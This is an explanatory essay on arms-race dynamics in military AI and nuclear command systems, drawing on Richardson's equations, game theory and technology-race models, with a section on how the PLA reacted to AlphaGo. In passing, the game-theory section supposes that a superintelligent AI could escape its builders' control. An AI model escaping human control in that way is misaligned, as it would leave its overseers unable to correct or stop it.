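# Arms-race dynamics in military AI, declared restraint, and how planners rank the danger of an AI-enabled nuclear arms race

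## What an AI-enabled nuclear arms race would be

In an AI-enabled nuclear arms race, rival states build up their nuclear forces, or the artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that warn of attack and command those forces, at least partly in response to each other's use of AI. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that nine countries now possess nuclear weapons and that the arms-control agreements that once limited the largest arsenals have collapsed. China is making its arsenal larger and more sophisticated. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that an order once led by the United States and Russia has become a more volatile one of three powers. All three are putting AI into their armed forces at the same time.

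### Military AI in 2026

Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, including for logistics, intelligence, planning, targeting and autonomous weapons. AI has no universally agreed definition. In *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the UN's disarmament office describes AI as systems that can learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions at roughly a human level.

For years diplomats talked mostly about autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets by themselves. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits a recent series of international summits with widening the discussion. Much of the actual use is in support work. The Pentagon is applying AI mainly to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office functions, according to the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear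 Stability in the Age of AI*, and American forces used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in the recent operations in Iran. China's uses include warship management, large language models that evaluate patterns of threat, and uncrewed systems for surveillance and strike, according to a February 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute cited in the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

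Military AI with no obvious nuclear role still matters for nuclear weapons because software that finds and tracks conventional targets may also find nuclear ones, and because the same armed forces operate both conventional and nuclear weapons.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side's effort is at least partly a response to the other's. Two states that buy similar weapons for unrelated reasons, such as a fall in price, are not in an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found that scholars mostly resist applying the term to AI as a whole, but accept that competition over AI could contain an arms race in its military uses.

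An arms race does not need an aggressor. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), now the standard account of the security dilemma, argues that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbours, but Britain had no purely defensive option at sea. The navy it needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, so Germany had reason to worry whatever Britain intended.

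The severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which Jervis divides into two questions. The first question is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. If less, an arms race tends to die down, because each side can restore its safety with a smaller addition than the one that alarmed it. The second question is whether, given the forces on both sides, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. If striking first is better, fear of a surprise attack can turn a crisis into a war that neither government sought.

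The other variable is whether outsiders can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. If they can, states content with what they have can recognise each other by their purchases of defensive arms, and a state that starts buying offensive arms gives the others some warning. Fortifications are almost purely defensive because they cannot move into enemy territory. Most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. AI is probably hard to classify too, since software that recognises a missile launcher in a satellite image can help a state see an attack coming or plan one.

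Beliefs about these variables can matter more than the facts. Before 1914, Europe's decision makers thought attackers had a great advantage, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. Trenches and machine guns then proved them wrong, with enormous loss of life. A government that overrates a rival's AI could make a similar mistake.

### Nuclear forces and the systems that command them

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. States protect it by putting missiles in hardened silos, moving them on vehicles, or hiding them at sea in submarines. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear forces to limit its ability to retaliate. The better one side becomes at counterforce, the less the other can rely on its second strike.

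Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, gave the example of a mobile launcher somewhere in a forest in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. American strategy includes threatening an adversary's nuclear forces. If the intelligence on the launcher were slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be confident of destroying it. Better tracking would reduce that number, and perhaps allow the United States to use a conventional weapon instead.

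Jervis's variables need some translation here. Nobody can fend off a full nuclear attack, but a secure second strike has much the same effect as a strong defence. Both sides can have one at once, and a state can cancel a rival's expensive search for a disarming first strike by spending much smaller sums on protecting its own forces. The usual meaning of "offensive" also turns upside down. Missile defences around cities, and very accurate warheads, count as offensive because they might let their owner strike and escape retaliation. Submarine-launched missiles count as defensive. In 1978 they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they are no use for hunting other submarines. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds, each with a nuclear version:

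| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | A security dilemma, though both sides may still feel safe enough. Both rely on well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each and think limited nuclear war impossible. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Both sides rely on submarines, and techniques for hunting submarines work very well. | Doubly stable. Both rely on submarines, nobody can hunt them effectively, and nobody takes limited nuclear strikes seriously. |

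Jervis thought it unlikely that submarine-hunting would ever become so effective. Much of the current worry about AI is that it could make submarine-hunting that effective, and make missiles on vehicles easier to find too. Jervis also saw how a peaceful state could create this danger without meaning to. A government that knows it would never exploit its advantage is likely to assume that its rival knows this too, and so see no harm in learning to track the rival's submarines.

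Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. In a crisis, sensors pick up what may be a launch, computers combine the reports, commanders confer with the president, and any order goes out to the crews. This sequence relies on war plans that officers drafted beforehand and on the daily work of keeping weapons and units ready. The American system has to control more than 3,700 weapons through over 250 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Its task is usually summed up as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never go off otherwise.

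Automation in these systems is old. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how American early warning already relies on semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Much of this technology appears to use programmed rules rather than models that learn from data, and it is unclear from public reporting whether NC3 uses generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The United States is now modernising all of NC3, so where to use AI in it is still partly undecided. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop saw little danger in using AI for maintenance but a good deal in using it to advise on whether to launch.

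### Three meanings of the phrase

"AI-enabled nuclear arms race" can refer to three different processes, and people who use the phrase do not always say which they mean.

One form of AI-enabled nuclear arms race is competition to put AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A state fears that a rival's warning and planning systems will let the rival decide faster, so it speeds up its own. This can happen without either side building more warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists workshop's account, China and the United States each assume that the other is combining AI with its nuclear systems in ways that could hurt them, a belief that could sustain such a race. The competitors may end up with less time to make decisions. A panellist at the Federation's later roundtable, which produced *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), argued that slowness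 can itself calm a nuclear crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy and other human channels.

In a second process, a state believes that AI could help a rival find its hidden missiles or submarines, so it builds more of them or keeps them on higher alert so that it can fire before losing them. Software for reading satellite images would be enough to trigger this, even without AI in nuclear command. China is the obvious candidate. Schwartz and Horowitz put its arsenal at about 600 warheads, on course for around 1,500 by 2035, and some experts at the 2025 workshop suspected that it was building because it doubted that its existing forces would survive an attack. That is a hypothesis about motive, and AI is at most one part of it. The same experts noted that China could also use AI to hide its launchers better.

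The third is automated retaliation, in which a state arranges for machines to launch its weapons because it thinks a rival has done the same or soon will. The Soviet system Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, is a partial precedent. It was meant to guarantee a counterstrike even if an American attack had killed the leadership. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own version. Governments might also wrongly believe that a rival has such a system. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that states would assume an adversary had already connected its early warning to an automatic launch.

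A state can use AI dangerously in this area without starting an arms race. For example, a state that had invaded a neighbour might automate its nuclear launches to make its threats against the neighbour's allies more believable and so deter them from intervening. This possibility most concerns Schwartz and Horowitz, whose example is Russia invading Estonia and threatening NATO. It would become an arms race only if another state built something in response.

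A promise of restraint may limit one kind of AI-enabled nuclear arms race but not another. In November 2024 China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Such a promise bears directly on automated retaliation. It limits competition within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) only where AI comes close to the decision to launch, and it does not limit the search for hidden missiles. A military officer could reasonably dismiss the prospect of machines launching missiles and still worry about satellites that help find them.

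### Who the planners are

A military planner is an official or officer who sets, or advises on, force requirements, war plans or spending priorities, such as how many missiles a country needs, what they should be able to hit, and which programme loses money when another runs over budget. General Anthony Cotton was speaking as a planner when, as head of US Strategic Command, he pointed to the value of AI for secure nuclear communications.

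Arms-control officials work on limits and negotiations with other states. They may sit in the same meetings and read the same intelligence as planners but worry about different things. Political leaders set the policy that planners carry out, and in the United States only the president can order nuclear use. Outside experts, in universities and think tanks, can study a danger for years without having to weigh it against practical problems such as a late submarine. These groups overlap because people change jobs. Vaddi, for example, has gone from the National Security Council to a policy role at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

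These distinctions limit what the available testimony can prove. A former arms-control official's recollection that colleagues in the Pentagon had other priorities is second-hand evidence about planners. A poll of "national security professionals" may include few planners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, for example, drew its 111 respondents in 2026 from several fields, only one of which was military planning.

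Planners can also rank a danger low without thinking it small. Their money and attention are limited, and a serious risk can still come behind an ageing missile force or a rival's growing one. One question is whether military planners really do place an AI-enabled nuclear arms race below their high-level concerns and, if so, which of its three forms they are discounting and why. The other is whether rivals hold back when one power announces that it will, or see a chance to gain an advantage.

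## How one state's build-up feeds another's

Whether a state reciprocates a rival's restraint or exploits it depends on how its own arming responds to the rival's. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began describing the causes of war in equations during the First World War, but his model of arms races reached a wide audience only in 1960. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the model's place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. Most analysts still think about arms races in Richardson's terms, including those who do not take his equations literally.

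### Richardson's equations

Take two hostile states, A and B. A's level of arms is x and B's is y. In Richardson's model the two levels change over time like this:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

On the left, dx/dt is how fast A's arms are growing. The term k·y makes A build faster the more arms B has, and k measures how strongly A reacts. The term −a·x is a drag that grows with A's own arsenal. Richardson thought of it as fatigue, since a large force wears out the country that pays for it. He called the last term, g, grievance. It is a constant push to arm that would exist even if B had no weapons, arising, for example, from a claim to B's territory. In the second line, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g for B.

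Some governments have openly followed rules of this kind. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. But Smith points out that the equation's terms have no fixed meaning. The drag term could represent fatigue, the speed at which a state moves towards a target it has set, or bureaucratic inertia, and the equation would be the same in each case.

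Setting both growth rates to zero gives the levels at which the arsenals stop changing, x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). When both states react to each other by building, they settle at these levels only if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the drags outweigh the reactions. If kl is greater, each increase leads to another and both arsenals grow without limit. Richardson thought that such growth could end in war, though Smith notes that it could in principle end in bankruptcy. Even when both states stop building, they can do so at levels where each would still gain by striking first.

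As an invented example, suppose a and b are 0.5, k and l are 0.3, g and h are 1, and time is measured in years. Then ab (0.25) is greater than kl (0.09), and both states settle at 5 units of arms. If neither reacted to the other, each would settle at 2, so the other 3 units are due to the rivalry. Nobody has measured values like these for military AI.

If each side overestimates the other's arms by half, it reacts to one and a half times the true level, so k and l are effectively 0.45 and both sides settle at 20. The 50% error quadruples the arsenals because it removes most of the margin by which the drags exceed the reactions. If only A makes the mistake, A settles at about 8.3, and B still rises to about 7 even though it estimates A's arms correctly. An error of two-thirds or more on both sides would remove the resting point altogether. The equations in *A mathematical model of arm races*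 (2025) track each side's estimated strength separately from its true strength.

A third state can have the same effect as a misjudgement. Suppose three states have the same drag and grievance as before, and each reacts at 0.3 to each of the other two. Any two of them alone would settle at 5. With all three, each state's reactions total 0.6 against a drag of 0.5, and all three arsenals grow forever. Smith mentions this as a general feature of the model, and it is worrying now that there are three major nuclear powers. It assumes that each state arms against the other two combined. A state that arms only against the stronger of its rivals would not add the two reactions together.

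### What restraint does to the rival

In the model, A shows restraint by cutting g to zero, which means it stops building for reasons of its own and builds only in response to B's arms. With the original numbers, B's arms level falls from 5 to about 3.1, although B has promised nothing and its own grievance is unchanged. A's level falls further, to about 1.9.

This takes time. After one year B is still at 4.9, and after three years it is at 4.4 while A is down to 3.3. A government that judged the experiment after a year could easily conclude that its rival was not responding. Real rivals would probably respond even more slowly, because intelligence and procurement take time, while the original equations let each state react at once to what the other has today. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) is one of several attempts to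 add such lags. It also adds a non-linear term for propaganda and psychological conflict, on the grounds that hardware is only part of an arms race.

All this assumes that B responds to A's strength by building. B might instead be an opportunist that builds faster the weaker A is, which makes l negative in the equations. With l at −0.3, B starts at about 0.59, and the same cut by A raises it to 1.47. B might also hardly react to A at all. Smith quotes the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who thought the idea of action and reaction dubious, if not simply false, and explained arms build-ups by the internal demands of each country's armaments policy. In that case l is zero, and B stays at 2 whatever A does.

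| How B reacts to A's arms | Before A's restraint | After A's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Builds more when A is strong (l = 0.3) | A 5.0, B 5.0 | A 1.9, B 3.1 |
| Takes no notice of A (l = 0) | A 3.2, B 2.0 | A 1.2, B 2.0 |
| Builds more when A is weak (l = −0.3) | A 2.4, B 0.59 | A 0.88, B 1.47 |

In Richardson's terms, the sign of l determines whether a rival will answer restraint or exploit it. Whatever the sign, A ends up with 60% of B's arms in every row, because a state with no grievance of its own matches only a fixed share of what its rival has (k divided by a). Even when B answers restraint by cutting its own forces, A still has fewer arms than B. An arms-control official might call the policy a success because the combined total fell, while a planner who has to think about fighting B would disagree because of the ratio.

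Unlike a cut, a declaration of restraint does not change x, so it can affect B only through h, B's grievance. If A's cut came with a pledge that B believed, and the pledge halved h, B would settle at about 1.6 in the first row instead of 3.1. A pledge that B did not believe would have no effect.

### Frightened rivals and opportunists

Robert Jervis named the two main explanations for a rival's build-up the spiral model and the deterrence model. In the spiral model, both states mostly want to be safe, but each assumes the other knows this and so can explain the other's arming only as hostility. The sensible policy is to reassure the rival, because firmness confirms its fears. In the deterrence model, the rival wants something that belongs to others and is looking for weakness. It would take reassurance as a sign that it can get away with more, so the sensible policy is to stand firm.

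The two diagnoses can fit the same behaviour. Fear for the survival of its forces would explain China's nuclear build-up, but so would a wish to coerce its neighbours while keeping the United States out. The diagnoses differ only in what they predict would happen if the other side changed course. If A in the example above raised g from 1 to 1.5, a frightened B would go up from 5 to about 5.9, while an opportunistic B would go down from 0.59 to about 0.15. But a state that always responds by building never finds out how its rival would have responded to restraint.

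People arguing about AI often assume one diagnosis or the other without saying so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) state theirs in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to build AI far beyond human ability, and they warn that an American rush to build it could provoke the race it is meant to win. This diagnosis follows the spiral model, and it depends on their reading of China being right.

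Statistical work can test parts of the two models. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) used data on 161 countries over 75 years to test whether countries that raised military spending had more conflict afterwards. They found no rise in the short run. A 12% increase in spending, about the size of an ordinary year's change, was associated with a 2% fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. This gives some support to deterrence. Countries tend to arm when they expect conflict, which probably biases the results against this finding.

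Benmelech and Monteiro's study of military spending and conflict provides limited evidence about arms races because it measures armed conflict, and a rival can respond to a build-up with a bigger one without anyone firing a shot. Most of the reduction in conflict in the country data also came from governments deterring rebels at home. For pairs of countries, they found no significant effect on direct conflict between the two, and a reduction only after they counted indirect conflict, such as backing the other's enemies. They also added the pair's spending together, so the result cannot show whose weapons deterred whom. Perhaps their most useful finding is that higher spending went with less conflict in the long run for democracies and slightly more for autocracies. The working paper had not been peer reviewed.

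### How well the equations fit real spending

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. Their spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, which is one of the patterns his equations can produce, and he took this as support for the model. He also noted that other wars had no arms race before them.

The best case since then is probably India and Pakistan, which Dunne and Smith (2007) used as their example of an action-reaction model in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*. There was evidence of a stable relationship from 1962 to 1997, with each country's spending responding to the other's. The relationship then seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. One reason may be that a country with a nuclear deterrent no longer feels it has to match its neighbour's tanks. Another may be that much of the rivalry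 moved into weapons that make up a small part of the budget. One break in one pair of countries is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

There is little evidence beyond this case. According to Smith, most surveys of the research find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. Dunne and Smith think theory gives little reason to expect stability. The strength of a state's reactions changes with its government, technology and other enemies, so k and l are unlikely to stay constant long enough to measure.

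Even a good fit would not prove that two countries are arming against each other, because their spending can rise together for other reasons. Each may have a powerful arms industry, both may be worried about someone else, or they may be allies. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) estimates that when the United States raises its military spending by one percentage point of GDP, its NATO allies raise theirs by 0.1 to 0.2 points over the next four years. Someone who applied Richardson's equations to those figures without knowing which countries they described might conclude that the United States was in an arms race with its own allies.

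A poor fit does not prove much either, because the fault may lie in how the test was set up rather than in Richardson's model. Researchers have to decide how to measure arms, which exchange rate to use, how long a state takes to react and what else to control for, and the estimates are sensitive to many of these choices. They can also keep adjusting these choices until the expected result appears.

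Military AI makes nearly all of this worse. Rivals worry about the capability a state gains, but spending measures only what the state puts in. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing ways of assessing its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. The most important race may also be asymmetric, with one side improving its search software while the other adds or hides mobile missiles. Richardson's model can in principle describe such a race, and Smith gives the example of castle design against siege equipment. But Dunne and Smith admit that researchers have concentrated on rivals accumulating the same weapons because those races are easier to estimate, and that this emphasis may be misleading. No published estimate yet gives the sign of l for American and Chinese military AI.

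### Choosing without knowing the rival

A government still has to decide whether to build, and game theory offers a simple way to think about that decision. It treats the decision as a single choice that each state makes without seeing the other's. Suppose each can either build a new system, such as AI that shortens the time between a warning and a launch order, or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both build, each gets 1, because they have spent the money, have less time to think in a crisis and have gained no advantage. A state that holds back while the other builds gets 0. The best choice then depends on the payoff to the state that builds while the other holds back.

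If the lone builder gets 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that builds gets 4 instead of 3 when its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 when its rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by building.

If the lone builder gets 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to run off after a hare. A state's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when p is more than one half. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both states hold back and one in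 which both build. Two sensible governments can end up in the worse one just because neither was confident enough that the other would hold back.

The one-half threshold depends on these particular payoffs. If building alone were worth 2.5, a state would need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If holding back alone were worth 0.5 instead of 0, just over one-third would be enough. A secure second strike probably raises that payoff, since a state that knows it can retaliate loses less if it has misjudged its rival. Arms races also involve repeated choices over many years. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that keeps building against a rival that copies its last move gets 4 in the first year and 1 each year after that, which soon adds up to less than the 3 a year it would get from mutual restraint.

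In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly everything, is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that winning would be worse than nobody racing, because the winner would risk provoking a war, losing control of the AI and wrecking its own political system. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

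A preference for joint restraint does not by itself guarantee restraint, as another of their examples shows. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, which it considers just as bad. The United States would then build, because it sees building as the smaller risk.

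Their argument depends on dangers to the builder, and most military AI does not endanger its builder on that scale. Better software for finding mobile launchers in satellite images poses little direct risk to the state that owns it and is most valuable when the rival has nothing similar, so competition over it looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. Automated retaliation fits a stag hunt better, because a malfunction could destroy the country that installed it. AI for warning and planning is somewhere in between, and two governments could disagree about which game they are playing. A government that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma will build even if the other is offering restraint in good faith.

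### Races to be first

Richardson's equations model how much each side builds, but in a race to field a new technology, much of the danger comes from what each side skips to get there sooner. A state that fears falling behind may cut testing short to save time and put an AI system into service before it knows how the system behaves.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this dynamic, in which the competitors are teams of AI developers but could also be states. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster. Disaster is worth 0 to every team, and success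 is worth 1 to the winner. A rival's success is worth 0 to a team under full enmity and 1 if there is no enmity.

A high μ means that ability matters a lot and cutting corners gains little. This makes the race safer, and so does lower enmity. More teams usually make it more dangerous. The surprise is what information does. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
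|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, ability matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, ability matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the danger is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because each can only choose a level of precaution that makes sense on average. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones skimp on safety because that is their only way to win. When every team's capability is known to all, the danger depends on the size of the leader's lead. At full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because any more caution would let the second team back into the race. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

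Full information therefore does worst in the top row, where it shows leaders that a race is close when they would not otherwise have known. In the bottom row, the teams mind losing less, so the second team drops out sooner, and a leader that can see this has less need to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the side with the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, think this is unrealistic because research involves luck. In their model, two states face the same choice between speed and safety, but a lead only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on what they call decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and over 99% of the time when it is 10, which is close to the earlier model.

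When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and can both relax, or that they are nearly level, which leads both to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so in most races it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. They expect high decisiveness when a new technology develops from an existing one, and low decisiveness when nobody is sure which approach will work. Some military AI, such as an image-recognition model adapted from a commercial one, seems closer to the first case, where openness is most likely to backfire.

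A wide gap between rivals can reduce risk or increase it, depending partly on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. Between bitter enemies, a wider gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary. A state that is losing badly and hates its rival has reason to gamble. This fits the suggestion, which Rendall and colleagues take from the strategist James Johnson, that automated nuclear decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Hatz points out that, in the same model, spending on safety can also increase the danger by making states comfortable with using immature systems sooner.

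All these models assume the race has a finish line, which may not be true of military AI. If the United States gets a faster warning system in 2028 and China gets one in 2030, both will then be running, and a false alarm in either could start a war that destroys both countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which the loser's carelessness can also cause the disaster. The more it can do so, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

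## How states judge what their rivals are doing

A government can only react to the arms it believes its rival has, whereas in Richardson's equations each state reacts to the arms its rival actually has. For military AI, a government has to base that belief on speeches, tenders, parades and the occasional demonstration by a private company, which usually leave out the most important facts.

### What outsiders can see

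Outsiders learn much of what they know about Chinese military AI from what China publishes. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, used publications and statements by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to judge where the PLA's AI programme was heading and what was getting in its way. These sources clearly show that Xi Jinping wants AI throughout the armed forces, but they show less clearly what any particular unit can do with it. They also go out of date. RAND's paper, published in March 2026, described the position in mid-2025.

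Military writings are also hard to interpret. In *Battlefield Singularity*, an early study of Chinese military AI, Kania (2017) found no sign that the PLA had a formal strategy for AI and warned that its officers probably disagreed with one another. An article by a colonel at a military academy might be a plan, a personal opinion or a bid for funding. Budgets often don't show what a state spends on AI, because the cost is included in the price of something else, such as a drone or a radar upgrade.

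Tenders are more specific. In November 2024 the PLA asked suppliers for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosives. Reuters, whose review of Chinese patents, tenders and research papers appeared in the Taipei Times (2025), could not establish whether anyone supplied them. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private rather than state-owned companies had won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Foreign analysts can download and test DeepSeek's open models, but not what a contractor has added for the PLA.

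Military exercises show equipment in use, but the government that holds them chooses which images to release. Chinese state media, for example, have released images of armed robot dogs in military drills. A photograph of one does not show whether it is choosing its own targets or a soldier is controlling it remotely.

Battlefield use of AI is harder to stage. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time. A foreign planner can count the strikes, but it is much harder to tell how many were made possible by software and how many by extra aircraft, more analysts or years of preparation.

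### What stays hidden

A satellite photograph can show how many launchers a base has but not what software they run. Two drones that look the same may behave quite differently, and a software update can make one behave like the other overnight.

Training data are just as hard to observe. A model trained on few infrared images of a certain class of ship may fail to recognise it, even if it recognises other ships well. Kania thought the PLA might struggle to collect and share data on its own forces and its potential enemies' forces. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has since solved this problem.

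How much authority a state gives a machine may be the most important fact that rivals cannot see, because it can depend on a setting or a standing order. A 2021 report by a United Nations panel described what Turkish-made drones in Libya could do without a link to their operators, but it did not establish that any of them had picked out and attacked a person by itself. The report is the usual source for the many accounts that name Libya as the first place where an autonomous weapon attacked people.

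This affects restraint as well as build-ups. A state that forbids its warning software to recommend a launch will have the same radars and bunkers as a state that allows it. If it announces the ban, its rivals will see no visible change in its forces.

States may soon rely partly on AI to interpret what their rivals are doing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA is interested in AI that would process huge amounts of public information to support strategic decisions. CSET thinks this could complicate signalling and the control of escalation. Diplomats have much less idea how a foreign AI model will interpret a carefully worded statement than how a foreign counterpart will.

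### Worst cases and mirror images

When the evidence runs out, analysts still have to give an answer, and one way is to assume the worst. A planner who overestimates a rival wastes money, whereas one who underestimates it could lose a war, so planners have a professional reason to overestimate. Kania's study shows how easily this can happen. She found little discussion in the PLA of the legal and ethical limits on military AI, and suggested that China might face fewer such limits than the United States. She also allowed that the discussion might only have been limited up to then. Foreign analysts would find it hard to tell whether an army was indifferent to these limits or debating them in private.

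Analysts can also assume that the rival thinks as they do, a habit known as mirror imaging. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on American and Chinese patterns of judgment, Abbe (2026) wants American policymakers to avoid this habit by learning more about how people in China perceive their surroundings and the other side.

A state can also borrow its rival's plans. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy of the mid-2010s for regaining a technological lead through AI and robotics. Kania found that they expected AI to matter in much the same areas as the American military did, such as uncrewed weapons and support for commanders' decisions. An American analyst who reads their writings will find plans that resemble the Pentagon's own, and may take them as independent evidence of where war is going, even though the Pentagon's plans may have influenced them.

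Some evidence suggests that people lean towards seeing threat when they guess what a rival is doing. *The Damocles Delusion* draws on experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and the writings of American officials during the Cold War. It concludes that people who feel their state is powerful see larger threats, because feeling powerful makes them rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs. If so, a state's leaders could become more frightened as it grows stronger. Gut feeling also seems to favour the deterrence model, which stresses standing firm and is one of the two diagnoses that Jervis described. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer find that intuitive judgment tends towards this model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. One of their four studies was an experiment that put people under time pressure.

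### What the PLA read into AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the Chinese board game Go. Kania reports that the match led to high-level seminars in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Influential Chinese strategists took AlphaGo's victory as a sign that AI could one day do the complex planning that commanders do in war. The PLA already feared a "generational gap" between its capabilities and those of the United States.

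Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, estimates the effect of AlphaGo's release using a collection of more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. It uses synthetic control, a technique for estimating what would have happened without an event. The researcher finds a weighted mix of comparison series that moved like the series of interest before the event, then checks whether the two diverge afterwards. Xiao found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in the PLA's publications on military AI, and called the release a "Sputnik moment" for China.

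Xiao also found that the Chinese researchers wrote about DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) brought this finding into the debate about whether the United States could reassure its rivals. They quote Xiao's conclusion that the researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". Patell and Guest want the American government to show that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. One objection is that companies, not the government, are building such AI. They reply in part that foreign governments may see little difference, even where the links between companies and the state are weak.

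The evidence that AlphaGo caught the PLA's attention is fairly good, since Kania and Xiao reached the same view by different methods. The size of its effect is less certain, because other events, including the Third Offset and China's national AI plan of July 2017, could also have increased publications on military AI in the same period. A comparison with other series cannot easily separate shocks that hit the same subject so close together. Publication counts also measure attention to AI, so even a doubling would not show how much AI weaponry the PLA was building.

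The Chinese researchers were not obviously wrong. DeepMind, a London laboratory, had made a program that played a board game, which is far from an American weapon. But by 2025 the Pentagon had given AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to DeepMind's owner, Google, and to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The link between company and state is still looser than the PLA's reading implies. Jungherr and colleagues mention the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to put on military uses of its systems.

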